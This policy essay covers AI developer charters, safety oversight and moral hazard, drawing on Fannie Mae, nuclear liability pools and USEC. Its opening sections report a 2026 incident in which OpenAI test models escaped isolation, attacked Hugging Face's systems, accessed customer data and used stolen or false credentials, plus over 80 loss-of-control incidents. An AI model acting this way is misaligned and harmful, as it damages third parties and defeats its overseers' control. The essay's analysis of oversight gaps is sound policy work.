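In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke out of an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI realised its models were responsible only about a week later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the models accessed five customer datasets.

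OpenAI had earlier warnings. Its responders linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". After a related failure on July 4, the company fixed the fault and resumed testing three days later.

The incident exposed a gap in the agreement. Clause 11 expressly lets the committee halt a release, but the models were still in testing. Clause 9 does cover development, so the committee could arguably have demanded better isolation or monitoring, but only if someone had told it about the problem. OpenAI has said that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards, but not whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings.

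Clause 8 also fits the case badly, because it limits what directors may consider, while the people who decided to keep the test running were apparently employees. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as potentially in breach of the clause because of the incident. That rating seems a little premature, since the events are strong evidence of poor monitoring but show little about what any director was thinking. An AI charter could close much of this gap by requiring staff to report specified warning signs to the safety committee within hours and by letting the committee stop tests as well as launches.

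OpenAI responded by publishing a technical report in August, commissioning an independent one, tightening internet access and adding monitoring. It also promised to update the Preparedness Framework and slowed some training in the meantime. These steps are sensible, but most were voluntary.

### California's lawsuit

In an October 2025 statement, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Bonta promised that "safety will be prioritized". On November 16, 2026, his office sued both OpenAI and the Foundation in San Francisco. Bonta wrote that month that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

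The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without enough monitoring and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its models more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

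The state's two legal grounds are California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) reports that, under the Unfair Competition Law, the state counts both misleading statements about safety and the models' own use of stolen or false credentials as deception. The state also considers it unfair in itself to develop very capable models without matching safeguards.

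Neither ground is a claim for breach of the memorandum, and the complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention it. The state may still use the agreement as evidence of what OpenAI had promised. But after the first serious accident, California based its case on laws that apply to any business, as clauses 23 and 28 had left it free to do.

Those laws are easier to use. The state can point to what OpenAI did and what it told the public, without proving what directors had in mind. The laws also cover decisions by employees and provide remedies. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that California wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people lost and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000, though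 a different way of counting could produce far more. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. Together, that demand and the court order are probably a more serious threat than the penalties.

Any penalty the Foundation paid in a lawsuit would come out of the charitable assets that Bonta is supposed to protect. Those assets had reached $167 billion by December 2026, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A small penalty would therefore hardly matter, but a large one would punish the charity for failing to control the company.

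The dispute over documents also raises doubts about the agreement. Clause 18 entitles Bonta's office to quarterly meetings with the company's senior staff and to "timely information" about its operations. If the complaint is accurate, the state did not get what it needed from those meetings or even from a subpoena on September 30. The memorandum sets no deadline for reporting an accident and gives the state no right to inspect records or question engineers.

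Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI as saying the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when AI agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. It also says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to do so. Its claim of constructive engagement is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoenas.

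OpenAI has a point about its competitors, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over such incidents in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers who signed that complaint, also signed Not For Private Gain's review of OpenAI, so the review is partly the work of someone opposing OpenAI in court.

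The nonprofits' suit uses the same Unfair Competition Law against companies that have no memorandum with California, so OpenAI's special duties may add little to a suit brought after an accident. The duties are more valuable for what the safety committee can do before one, and Kolter's two delays are better evidence of that than anything in the lawsuit. California's case was less than three weeks old in early December 2026, and no ruling had emerged.

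### Who can enforce the mission

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, had already tried to enforce its mission in court. In *Musk v. Altman*, the trial at which Kolter testified, Musk claimed that OpenAI took his money and then abandoned its nonprofit purpose. ArcaMax reported that a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 because he had waited too long to file it. The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and it gives little guidance on whether a donor who sued promptly could win.

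Bonta's office had declined to join Musk's lawsuit. PYMNTS reported that the office saw no compelling public interest in joining and worried that Musk wanted OpenAI's charitable resources for himself. Musk had led a $97 billion bid for control of OpenAI that February. This concern shows a problem with private enforcement, since the people rich enough to fight a frontier developer in court may well be its competitors. But the trial had one clear public benefit, because without it outsiders might not know that the committee had ever delayed a model.

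The memorandum gives no enforcement rights to donors, users or people whom a model might harm. Stockholders with enough shares can sue over the company's balancing duty, but they are the people whose financial interests clause 8 requires directors to ignore. The Foundation could replace the company's directors, but most of them are also its own directors. So enforcement is left to the attorneys general, elected officials with many other duties.

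Other groups can only ask the two attorneys general to act. The Economic Security Project reported that in May 2026 the EyesOnOpenAI coalition wrote to Bonta, California's attorney general, asking for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sold shares to the public and a review of whether the agreement protected the nonprofit's independence. Bonta could do both on his own authority. He would need OpenAI's consent to add a definition of "safety and security" or a schedule of penalties to the memorandum, and he had already given the company the approval it wanted.

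## Implicit guarantees and moral hazard

California's agreement with OpenAI commits no public money, so it gives lenders no reason to expect a government rescue. A charter from Congress could easily create that expectation, even if Congress did not intend it. The mortgage enterprises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac borrowed cheaply for decades because lenders assumed the government would rescue them, although no law required it to. Economists call such a belief an implicit guarantee. It creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss, which a safety duty has to counteract.

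### How lenders came to expect a rescue

Fannie Mae started in 1938 as a government corporation, and Congress converted it into a private company with a public charter in 1968. Congress chartered Freddie Mac in 1970. Both bought mortgages from the banks that made them. They kept some and borrowed to pay for them. They bundled others into mortgage-backed securities, which entitle investors to the homeowners' payments, and promised to cover any payments that homeowners missed.

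The companies stated in the prospectus for each security that the government did not back their debt. Treasury Secretary John Snow also denied any guarantee before Congress in September 2003 and again that October. Most investors believed in one anyway. *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity* (Passmore, 2005) lists the signs that persuaded them. The companies had a line of credit at the Treasury, and the Federal Reserve provided them with financial services. They were exempt from securities registration and some taxes, and banks faced fewer limits on holding their debt. The government set housing goals for them. They were also so large that investors could reasonably doubt that officials would let them go bankrupt.

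Lenders who expected a rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted lower interest. Passmore estimates that the two companies borrowed at about 40 basis points (0.4 percentage points) less than highly rated private financial companies. On the $1.4 trillion they owed in the early 2000s, that was worth about $5.6 billion a year. Borrowing another $100 billion would be worth another $400 million a year, which gave them a strong reason to grow. They almost always grew faster than the mortgage market. As they grew, more banks and home buyers came to depend on them, so their failure would have done more damage. That made a rescue more likely and gave lenders more reason to expect one. By September 2008 the two companies held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home mortgages (Frame, Fuster and colleagues, *The Rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, 2015).

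Congress would find it hard to charter an AI developer without giving investors similar signs of government backing. Such a charter could plausibly include tax relief, public credit and directors appointed by the president. A clause denying any guarantee would be worth including, but Fannie Mae's experience suggests that few lenders would believe it.

### Who kept the subsidy

Congress never voted on the size of the federal subsidy to the housing government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs). Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, noted that the companies' own actions largely determined it. Crippen (2001), then director of the Congressional Budget Office, repeated the point to a House subcommittee in *Federal Subsidies for the Housing GSEs* and estimated the subsidy's value.

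The office compared the interest rates the companies paid with those paid by 70 large financial firms. It multiplied the difference by the companies' new debt and added up the savings over the years the debt would probably last. To find how much of the savings reached home buyers, it compared rates on mortgages small enough for the companies to buy with rates on larger "jumbo" mortgages. Passmore later made a similar estimate for the whole stock of debt over 25 years, which is why the totals in the table differ so much.

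| | Crippen, 2001 | Passmore, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| What the estimate covers | Benefits from securities issued in 2000 | 25 years of benefits |
| Advantage on debt | 0.41 percentage points | About 0.40 points |
| Total subsidy to the two companies | $10.6 billion | $149 billion |
| Reduction in mortgage rates | 0.25 points | About 0.07 points |
| Amount that reached home buyers | $6.7 billion | $33 billion |
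| Amount that shareholders kept | $3.9 billion | $79 billion, after tax |

The two estimates are close on the borrowing advantage but differ on its effect on mortgage rates. Passmore relied on work with two colleagues that adjusted for other differences between jumbo and smaller loans and found that only about 16% of the advantage reached mortgage rates, saving a typical homeowner about $63 a year. The effect on mortgage rates is very small, and Passmore acknowledges that mismeasuring it by 3 basis points would change the shareholders' share by about $10 billion. Passmore's range for that share is $53 billion to $106 billion.

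Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac objected to almost every step. At times they suggested that they received no subsidy, because the government never sent them a cheque. Crippen answered that other financial firms would gladly pay for the same privileges. The companies also credited some of their cheap borrowing to their own efficiency. Crippen had found no evidence to measure this effect, so he left it out and admitted that his estimate might be too high as a result. Their claim that competition forced them to pass on the whole subsidy was weaker. They put their share of the market at 22.7%, but this figure left out the securities they guaranteed and included in the market many mortgages that they could not buy or that other government programmes guaranteed. With those corrections, their share was at least 71%.

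Fannie Mae also wanted credit for lower rates on mortgages it had never bought. The Congressional Budget Office replied that an equally selective set of corrections would produce a much larger subsidy estimate. Its *Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs* reports that the total subsidy to all the housing enterprises, including the Federal Home Loan Banks, rose to $23 billion in 2003. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept $6.3 billion, a third of the subsidy they received.

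Even on the estimate more favorable to the companies, the public provided $10.6 billion in 2000 to deliver $6.7 billion to home buyers. A state that offered an AI developer cheap credit to encourage safety research would face the same problem, because the developer could spend the money on a larger training run instead. Paying for the research directly seems better.

### Thin capital and the rescue

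A company's capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. Congress let Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac hold capital equal to only 2.5% of the mortgages they owned and 0.45% of those they guaranteed, less than private lenders would normally demand. Passmore estimates that without the implicit subsidy the companies would have needed capital of 8% to 10% of their assets, more than double what they had, and would have kept perhaps 30% to 60% of their mortgage holdings.

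Home buyers would hardly have noticed the change. The companies could have bought just as many mortgages and sold them on as securities instead of borrowing to keep them. So borrowing to hold mortgages, the part of the business that relied most on the guarantee and carried most of the risk, did little for the public.

House prices began to fall in 2006, and mortgage losses followed. In the first two weeks of July 2008, shares in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac fell by another 50%, partly because a Wall Street report suggested they might need as much as $75 billion in new capital. According to an account published by Brookings (2018), Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson would not let them fail because he feared for the housing market, the wider economy, and the dollar's standing as the world's main reserve currency. On September 6 the government took control of both companies through conservatorship,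 and the Treasury eventually put in roughly $190 billion.

The companies' lenders got their money back in full, as they had expected. Shareholders lost almost everything except the dividends they had already received. The Treasury later collected more from the companies than it had paid in, but the guarantee still had a cost from the day lenders began to rely on it. Fire insurance likewise costs something to provide even if the house never burns down.

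The two companies' role in causing the crisis is still disputed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, concluded in 2011 that they had contributed to it but were not a primary cause. They had followed Wall Street into risky lending, but their loans performed better. Among borrowers with credit scores below 660, 6.2% of the companies' mortgages were seriously delinquent at the end of 2008, compared with 28.3% of those in private securities. Peter Wallison, a commissioner, dissented and put most of the blame on government housing policy, including the goals that pushed the companies towards weaker borrowers.

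Remarks published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian policy group, emphasise leverage instead. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had little capital behind their mortgages, and international rules let banks hold little capital against the companies' securities, so even modest losses could have brought down the system. This is probably the most important point for moral hazard, and it holds no matter who started the bad lending.

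### The guarantee as an option

*An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* (Merton, 1977) treated a guarantee as a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price. If a company's assets fall below its debts, the owners can in effect hand the assets to the guarantor, who pays the debts in full.

A hypothetical company has assets of 100 and debts of 97, so its owners have put in 3. There is no interest, and where the table gives two outcomes, they are equally likely.

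| Assets end at | Owners receive | Guarantor pays | Value of equity | Value of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 120 or 80 | 23 or 0 | 0 or 17 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| 140 or 60 | 43 or 0 | 0 or 37 | 21.5 | 18.5 |

With assets that end at 120 or 80, the owners either keep 23 or lose their 3. On average they receive 11.5, which is 8.5 more than they put in, and the guarantor pays 8.5. If they choose assets that end at 140 or 60, the assets still average 100, but the owners receive 21.5 on average and the guarantor pays 18.5. The added risk therefore moves an average of 10 from the public to the owners.

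Without a guarantee, lenders would prevent this by paying only 88.5 for a promise of 97 in the first case and 78.5 in the second, so the owners would bear the cost of the extra risk. Even with a guarantee, the owners may not keep the whole gain, since competition can force them to share it with customers, as Fannie Mae partly did.

The incentives get worse once a company is in trouble. Suppose it owes 97 in guaranteed debt and its assets have fallen to 80, so the equity would be worth nothing if the company closed. The managers find a bet that would leave the assets at either 110 or 30, with equal probability. The bet loses 10 on average, but the owners get 13 if it succeeds, while the guarantor's expected cost rises from 17 to 33.5. An AI developer that was running out of cash and had one doubtful model that might save it would be in a similar position.

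### When the loss is physical

Moral hazard can arise without lenders. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 2% chance of causing an accident that does $5 trillion of damage, and a $30 billion safety measure would cut that chance to 1%. The measure would reduce society's expected loss by 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion, so it is well worth its cost. But limited liability caps the owners' loss at the $1 trillion the company is worth, so the measure would reduce their expected loss by only $10 billion. A developer that considers only its owners' money would therefore not adopt it.

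The people who would suffer the other $4 trillion of damage are in effect guarantors of the company. Unlike lenders, they cannot read its accounts and demand a higher interest rate. They also receive nothing for the risk they bear.

An expected rescue would make this worse. If the owners thought that the government needed the company and would let them keep half the value of their shares after an accident, the measure would be worth only $5 billion to them. It would pay for itself only if they faced a loss of at least $3 trillion. Directors with a strict safety duty would still have to adopt the measure, but doing so would cost the shareholders $20 billion, and the shareholders would complain to them.

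### Liability pools and caps

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with this problem for nuclear power, at first by protecting the companies. Private insurers would cover a reactor for only $60 million, and companies were reluctant to build while they faced larger claims. Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million. From 1975 it began to replace the government's share with a pool funded by reactor owners. Operators now buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all American reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Beyond that they owe nothing, and Congress would decide how to help the victims.

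A pool gives each company a reason to worry about the others. If the developer's rivals would owe $2 trillion between them after its accident, the safety measure would be worth $20 billion to them and $10 billion to the developer, which together just covers the cost. The rivals would have reason to press for the measure or to pay for part of it. Nuclear operators did set up a body to inspect one another's plants in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. (They probably feared losing public support for nuclear power more than they feared the payments.)

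Such a pool would be harder to build for AI. There are dozens of American nuclear plants but only a handful of frontier developers. Their shares would probably all fall after a catastrophe, just when the pool needed their money. Developers also compete far more directly than power companies do, and each would be reluctant to let its rivals inspect an unreleased model.

A liability cap counteracts the pool by reducing the developer's incentive to invest in safety. If Congress limited the developer's liability to $100 billion, the safety measure would be worth only $1 billion to it. Caps can also be far too low to cover the worst accidents. Japan's government estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, roughly ten times the American pool. Ball's proposal to shield certified AI developers from claims over misuse partly shares the drawback of a cap.

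The best argument for the nuclear liability cap is that Congress wrote it into law, so legislators can debate the limit and charge for the protection. They could have done the same with Fannie Mae. Crippen mentioned guarantee fees, limits on the companies' mortgage holdings and an auction of the charter as ways to reduce the shareholders' portion of the subsidy while letting the companies operate much as before.

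### Capital rules

A government can also require the owners to put in more of their own money. If the company in the option example had capital of 20 and debts of 80, a bet that left its assets worth either 120 or 80 would cost the guarantor nothing. A riskier bet that left them worth 140 or 60 would still cost the guarantor 10 on average, so the capital requirement has to rise with the risk. A fixed percentage, such as Fannie Mae's 2.5%, gives a company reason to look for the riskiest assets classed as safe under the rule.

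For AI, capital rules would address only the smaller part of the problem, because no developer could hold enough capital to pay for $5 trillion of damage. A large reserve would still pay for delays and make a developer less likely to face a choice between a dangerous launch and bankruptcy. A charter could require a developer to keep enough cash to operate for a year without launching a new model.

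### Charter value

The other way to restrain owners is charter value, the profit they would lose along with the charter. Suppose the charter in the option example is worth C to the owners for as long as the company survives. If they keep the assets safely at 100, they have 3 + C. If they bet on 120 or 80, they have 11.5 + C/2 on average, because the company fails half the time and loses the charter. The safe choice is better for them than this bet when C is more than 17, and better than the bet on 140 or 60 when C is more than 37.

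*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) argues that growing competition made American bank charters less valuable, so banks had less to lose from taking risks and holding less capital. This would explain why deposit insurance, which charged banks a fixed rate however much risk they took, worked well for most of its 50 years and ran into major problems only in the early 1980s. In a working paper of the same name, Keeley tested this on 85 large banking companies between 1970 and 1986. Those with a high market value relative to the book value of their assets held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer.

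The evidence fits the theory, but good management could also give a bank both a high market value and low risk, and later studies have found mixed results. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are hard to reconcile with the theory. Passmore attributed about two-thirds of their market value to the implicit subsidy, so their owners had a great deal to lose, yet both companies operated with very little capital. Perhaps they thought that house prices would never fall nationwide. They may also have expected to keep their charters and most of their profits after any rescue.

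Charter value has one big advantage over liability in enforcing a safety duty, because the state can threaten to revoke a charter before anyone is hurt. The developer that skips the $30 billion measure comes out $20 billion ahead. If its charter is worth $400 billion and inspectors would notice the omission half the time, certain revocation would mean an expected loss of $200 billion, and the developer would adopt the measure. But if it thought the state would carry out the threat only one time in ten, the expected loss would be $20 billion, just enough to cancel the gain from skipping the measure. At one time in twenty, the expected loss would fall to $10 billion, and the developer would skip it.

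Protection from rivals makes a charter valuable, but it also makes the developer harder to replace and the threat of revoking the charter less credible. The threat is more credible if the state can impose losses on the owners while keeping the company running, as it did with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. This would affect owners' behavior only if they knew about it in advance. The company's supervisor would also need to detect a breach of the charter, which depends on how much power the supervisor has.

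### Do AI companies already have a guarantee?

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", referring to financing for data centres and chips. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, soon wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" (The Edge Singapore). Unnamed officials said the idea was not under consideration (Bloomberg, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. Tom's Hardware (2025) reports that OpenAI had also proposed making AI data centres eligible for federal manufacturing incentives, a subsidy that would leave losses with investors.

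The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025) announced a letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren compared the company's borrowing with earlier cases of risky bets followed by bailouts. In the letter, which the committee also published, she suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have to rescue it. Such entanglement can also develop without a plan, much as it did through Fannie Mae's ordinary growth.

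The official denials resemble the one in Fannie Mae's prospectus, so they are weak evidence about what a government would do in a crisis. Sacks argued more convincingly that the country had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed. This is plausible if one company fails because of its own mistakes, but less so if investors lose confidence in the whole industry. The argument would not apply under a charter that gave a single company a protected lead, as in one version of Bostrom's proposal.

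The sums at stake have grown since then. OpenAI earned $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its operating loss rose to $10.9 billion from $10.1 billion in the previous quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Anthropic had long-term commitments of roughly $900 billion. The biggest technology companies spent about $800 billion on data centres and equipment in 2026, and one projection puts AI investment at $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6% of the US economy (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026, *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*).

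Losses on this scale do not by themselves imply a guarantee. Fannie Mae financed itself almost entirely with debt, while OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on shareholders, who know they could lose their money. A guarantee of the two developers' debt would therefore be worth much less, relative to their size, than the guarantee of Fannie Mae's debt was.

Debt matters more for the data centres. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, expects companies to borrow more of the money they invest, but judges the risks to financial stability to be moderate. A researcher writing for the business school Chicago Booth ran a stress test and concluded that the situation was not a repeat of 2008. *After the AI Crash* (2026) gives a more worried assessment, because the economy relies so heavily on AI investment and much of the financing is opaque. The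 economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh argues, in research described by Columbia Business School, that complex financing spreads the risk to pension funds and other investors without reducing it. If he is right, a crash would hurt many people who never chose to invest in AI, and they would add to the pressure for a rescue.

The interest rates lenders charge should eventually show whether they expect a government rescue. *The Debt-Fueled AI Build-Out May Already be Too Big to Fail* reports that investment-grade companies were paying only about 0.8 percentage points more than the Treasury to borrow, despite several AI-related bond sales of $25 billion each. Analysts at Bank of America attributed the small gap to emergency lending facilities that the Federal Reserve created during the pandemic and could reopen. That would be a kind of implicit guarantee, but it covers large companies in general.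 To find one specific to AI, economists would have to repeat Crippen's comparison, checking whether AI companies borrow more cheaply than others with similar finances.

The clearest sign of how the government might react was its intervention at the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026, amid allegations about his personal relationships, and AI shares fell sharply. *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026) reports that President Trump called into a board meeting to argue for Huang's return. The board reinstated him on November 23, and the S&P 500 rose 4.7% that day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had wanted a chief executive from outside the company but softened his position. Trump later said that the intervention had prevented a market collapse, according to *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate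 Huang* (Casiano and Sorace, 2026).

Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reports that critics saw the episode as the first government bailout of the AI industry. "Bailout" is an overstatement, since Nvidia was very profitable and received no public money. But investors learned that a fall in AI shares could bring the president into a company's boardroom within days. A developer might reasonably conclude that the same government would hesitate to revoke its charter, or even to halt a launch, if doing so was likely to make markets fall.

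Some campaigners want to rule out AI bailouts in advance. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to reject public money for the industry under any circumstances, and Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges policymakers to prepare to resist demands for it. Such a promise is hard to believe unless officials have an alternative in a crisis. A charter could help by specifying which investors would lose their money first and who would keep the company's models secure and its essential services running, so that officials could let the owners fail without shutting everything down.

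## How chartered bodies drift from their mission

Mission drift is the gradual replacement of an organisation's stated public purpose by other aims. Outsiders cannot observe aims directly, so it is more useful to define drift as a change in what a body does, measured against its charter, that no legislature decided. Fannie Mae, for example, borrowed more and more to hold mortgages, which did little for home buyers, yet Congress never voted to change the company's purpose. To detect drift, an observer needs to establish a baseline from the charter, compare figures for the same activity at two dates, and check whether the legislature passed any law in between that decided the change.

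An open change of mission is different from drift, even if the new mission is worse. In 1977 Congress gave the Federal Reserve the goal of maximum employment alongside stable prices, and voters knew whom to hold responsible. The East India Company, by contrast, was governing parts of India before Parliament had decided whether a trading company should. A change of legal form, such as OpenAI's, is not drift in itself, because a company can change its form and carry on as before. Laws that the company itself lobbied for are awkward cases. They count as open changes under this definition, but the company's lobbying is still worth recording.

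### A listed company with a security duty

The US Enrichment Corporation (USEC) is the nearest precedent for giving a listed company a safety duty. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over 20 years. Russia diluted the uranium into reactor fuel. USEC, as the US government's agent, accepted the shipments, paid Russia for the enrichment and resold it to power companies. Each shipment removed material that someone could have used in a bomb. USEC kept this job after it was privatised in July 1998.

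The duty conflicted with profit within about a year, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000). USEC paid Russia a price that rose with inflation, while the market price of enrichment fell. It still made money on the Russian fuel because customers had signed long contracts at older, higher prices, but it made less than it had projected at the time of the sale. In September 1999 it considered resigning as agent unless the government paid it $200 million over two years. The energy secretary replied that USEC's figures did not justify the request and that its true need "may be much lower, or zero". In December USEC decided to stay without the money, saying that giving up the programme would cost it more in the long run.

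USEC therefore kept the duty because it was still good business. The company had said openly that its priority was to remain profitable, and its directors might well have resigned the role if it had become unprofitable. USEC could resign on 30 days' notice, but it had to keep buying for the rest of that year and all of the next. An AI charter could include a similar rule, requiring a developer that gave up its charter to keep guarding its existing models for a fixed period.

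The government had prepared badly for the dispute. A presidential order of 1998, reproduced in the U.S. Code, had set up a committee of officials to oversee the privatised company. The committee was supposed to have procedures for choosing another agent, but it had none when USEC threatened to resign. Officials interviewed other companies but gave GAO no written comparison of them, and the committee kept no minutes. The Department of Energy pointed out that it would have had more than a year to find a replacement. That is a fair answer about the shipments, but USEC was still in a good position to ask for money because no replacement had been named.

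USEC also had a vaguer public task. The 1996 law that authorised its sale was meant to keep the government's two enrichment plants running and protect a reliable American supply of uranium. By 2000 Russian fuel made up more than half of USEC's sales, and it could not run both plants efficiently. It had promised the Treasury not to close either before January 2005, except after a "significant event", such as a credit rating below investment grade. The rating agencies downgraded it in February 2000, which released it from the promise when keeping both plants open had become expensive. In June it announced that it would stop enrichment at its Portsmouth, Ohio, plant the following year. The nuclear regulator could have withdrawn the company's operating certificate, but its chairman concluded that doing so would itself harm the domestic supply.

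USEC was meanwhile selling natural uranium that the Department of Energy had given it. Its revenue from these sales rose from $25.9 million in fiscal 1997 to $101.6 million in fiscal 2000, although the price of uranium was falling. American uranium production fell by 23% between 1995 and 1999. USEC called its sales prudent. Cheap foreign uranium was also pushing the price down. But Congress had wanted the privatization of USEC to spare the mining industry, and USEC drifted from that aim without any change in the law, almost quadrupling its revenue from sales that probably hurt the industry.

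The Russian purchases ended on schedule in 2013, after Russia had delivered uranium from all 500 tons. USEC stopped enriching uranium that May and went bankrupt in March 2014. *US Energy Department said to have illegally transferred uranium to private firm* attributes this to weak demand, an outdated plant and a shortage of capital for new technology. The department had tried to help. As GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014) explains, USEC was the only company enriching uranium with American technology, which the department said it needed for nuclear weapons, and in 2012 and 2013 the department transferred uranium to it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, reports GAO's finding that four such transfers broke the privatisation law or the department's own guidance. The Office of Senator Markey put the bankrupt company's value at about $17 million. Its shareholders had lost nearly everything,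 but the government had nobody else to turn to. (The damage to defence has been limited so far. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) reports that the government has enough enriched uranium for national security until the 2040s.)

USEC was required to buy Russian uranium in specified amounts, at specified prices and by specified dates, and it did so for 15 years as a private company. Its goal of maintaining a reliable domestic supply had no such numbers attached, and it gave way to commercial pressure within two years of privatization. Most of what the public would want from a safe AI developer is closer to the supply goal than to the purchase requirement.

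### From home loans to general bank funding

Congress created the Federal Home Loan Banks in 1932 to lend to the savings institutions and insurers that provided most mortgages. The 11 regional banks that exist today belong to their members, the financial institutions that borrow from them. An implicit guarantee like Fannie Mae's lets the banks borrow cheaply, and they lend the money to members against collateral, which at first had to be home mortgages.

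The Federal Home Loan Banks came under pressure when their customers, savings institutions, collapsed in large numbers in the 1980s. In 1989 Congress let commercial banks join if they held at least 10% of their assets in home mortgages. Layton (2024), who ran Freddie Mac from 2012 to 2019, writes in *The GSE Public-Private Hybrid Model Flunks Again* that one executive from that time told him the Home Loan Banks' own managers had lobbied for the change. Congress also widened the range of collateral the Home Loan Banks accept, which now includes mortgage securities that many banks hold as a reserve even if they make no home loans. These changes were not drift, because Congress decided them.

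The Home Loan Banks drifted from their mission in how they used their new freedom. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), applies the 10% test only when a member joins. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) notes that the regulator restricts the collateral for a loan but not how the member uses the money. According to Layton, at least one Home Loan Bank advertised its loans as often cheaper than deposits. The New York bank's annual report for 2022 described its business as providing liquidity and dividends to members, and did not mention housing.

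The change became obvious in March 2023, when several regional banks were failing. In the week beginning March 13, the Home Loan Banks lent $675.6 billion, the most in their history, according to FHFA's *FHLBank System at 100* (2024). They had also lent more than $60 billion to four banks that failed or closed that spring, including Silicon Valley Bank. The Home Loan Banks lost nothing on these loans because they held ample collateral and had first claim on it, ahead of the government's deposit insurer. They therefore had little reason to check whether a borrower was sound, and even less to check whether it financed homes.

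CBO estimated that the system would receive $7.3 billion in subsidies in fiscal 2024 and pay $350 million, about 5% of that, towards affordable housing. The Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, compares a similar housing payment in 2023 with the $3.4 billion that members received in dividends. These comparisons make the drift look worse than it was, since cheap loans to members also lower mortgage rates somewhat. CBO did not estimate by how much, because a bank's money is interchangeable, so nobody can trace a particular loan to a particular house. The public has therefore been paying for a housing programme without knowing how much of the money reaches home buyers.

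The regulator's measure could not have shown the change, because FHFA compares each Home Loan Bank's lending and mortgage purchases with its debt. A loan to Silicon Valley Bank therefore counted for as much as a loan to a small mortgage lender. FHFA has planned a clearer mission statement with new measures and thresholds, and has considered giving each bank a separate examination grade for its mission. In March 2025, *The Federal Home Loan Bank System and Selected Policy* (Getter, 2025) still described the fit between the banks' lending role and their public mission as a leading issue for Congress.

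### Sallie Mae's planned exit

Sallie Mae, originally the Student Loan Marketing Association, gave up its charter openly. Congress created it in 1972 to buy student loans from banks, which could then lend the money again. Under its charter in the U.S. Code, the president appointed seven of the 21 directors. The board could start new activities to meet students' credit needs, but only to support other lenders and "not to replace or compete with" them. In return, Sallie Mae borrowed cheaply and paid no state or local income tax.

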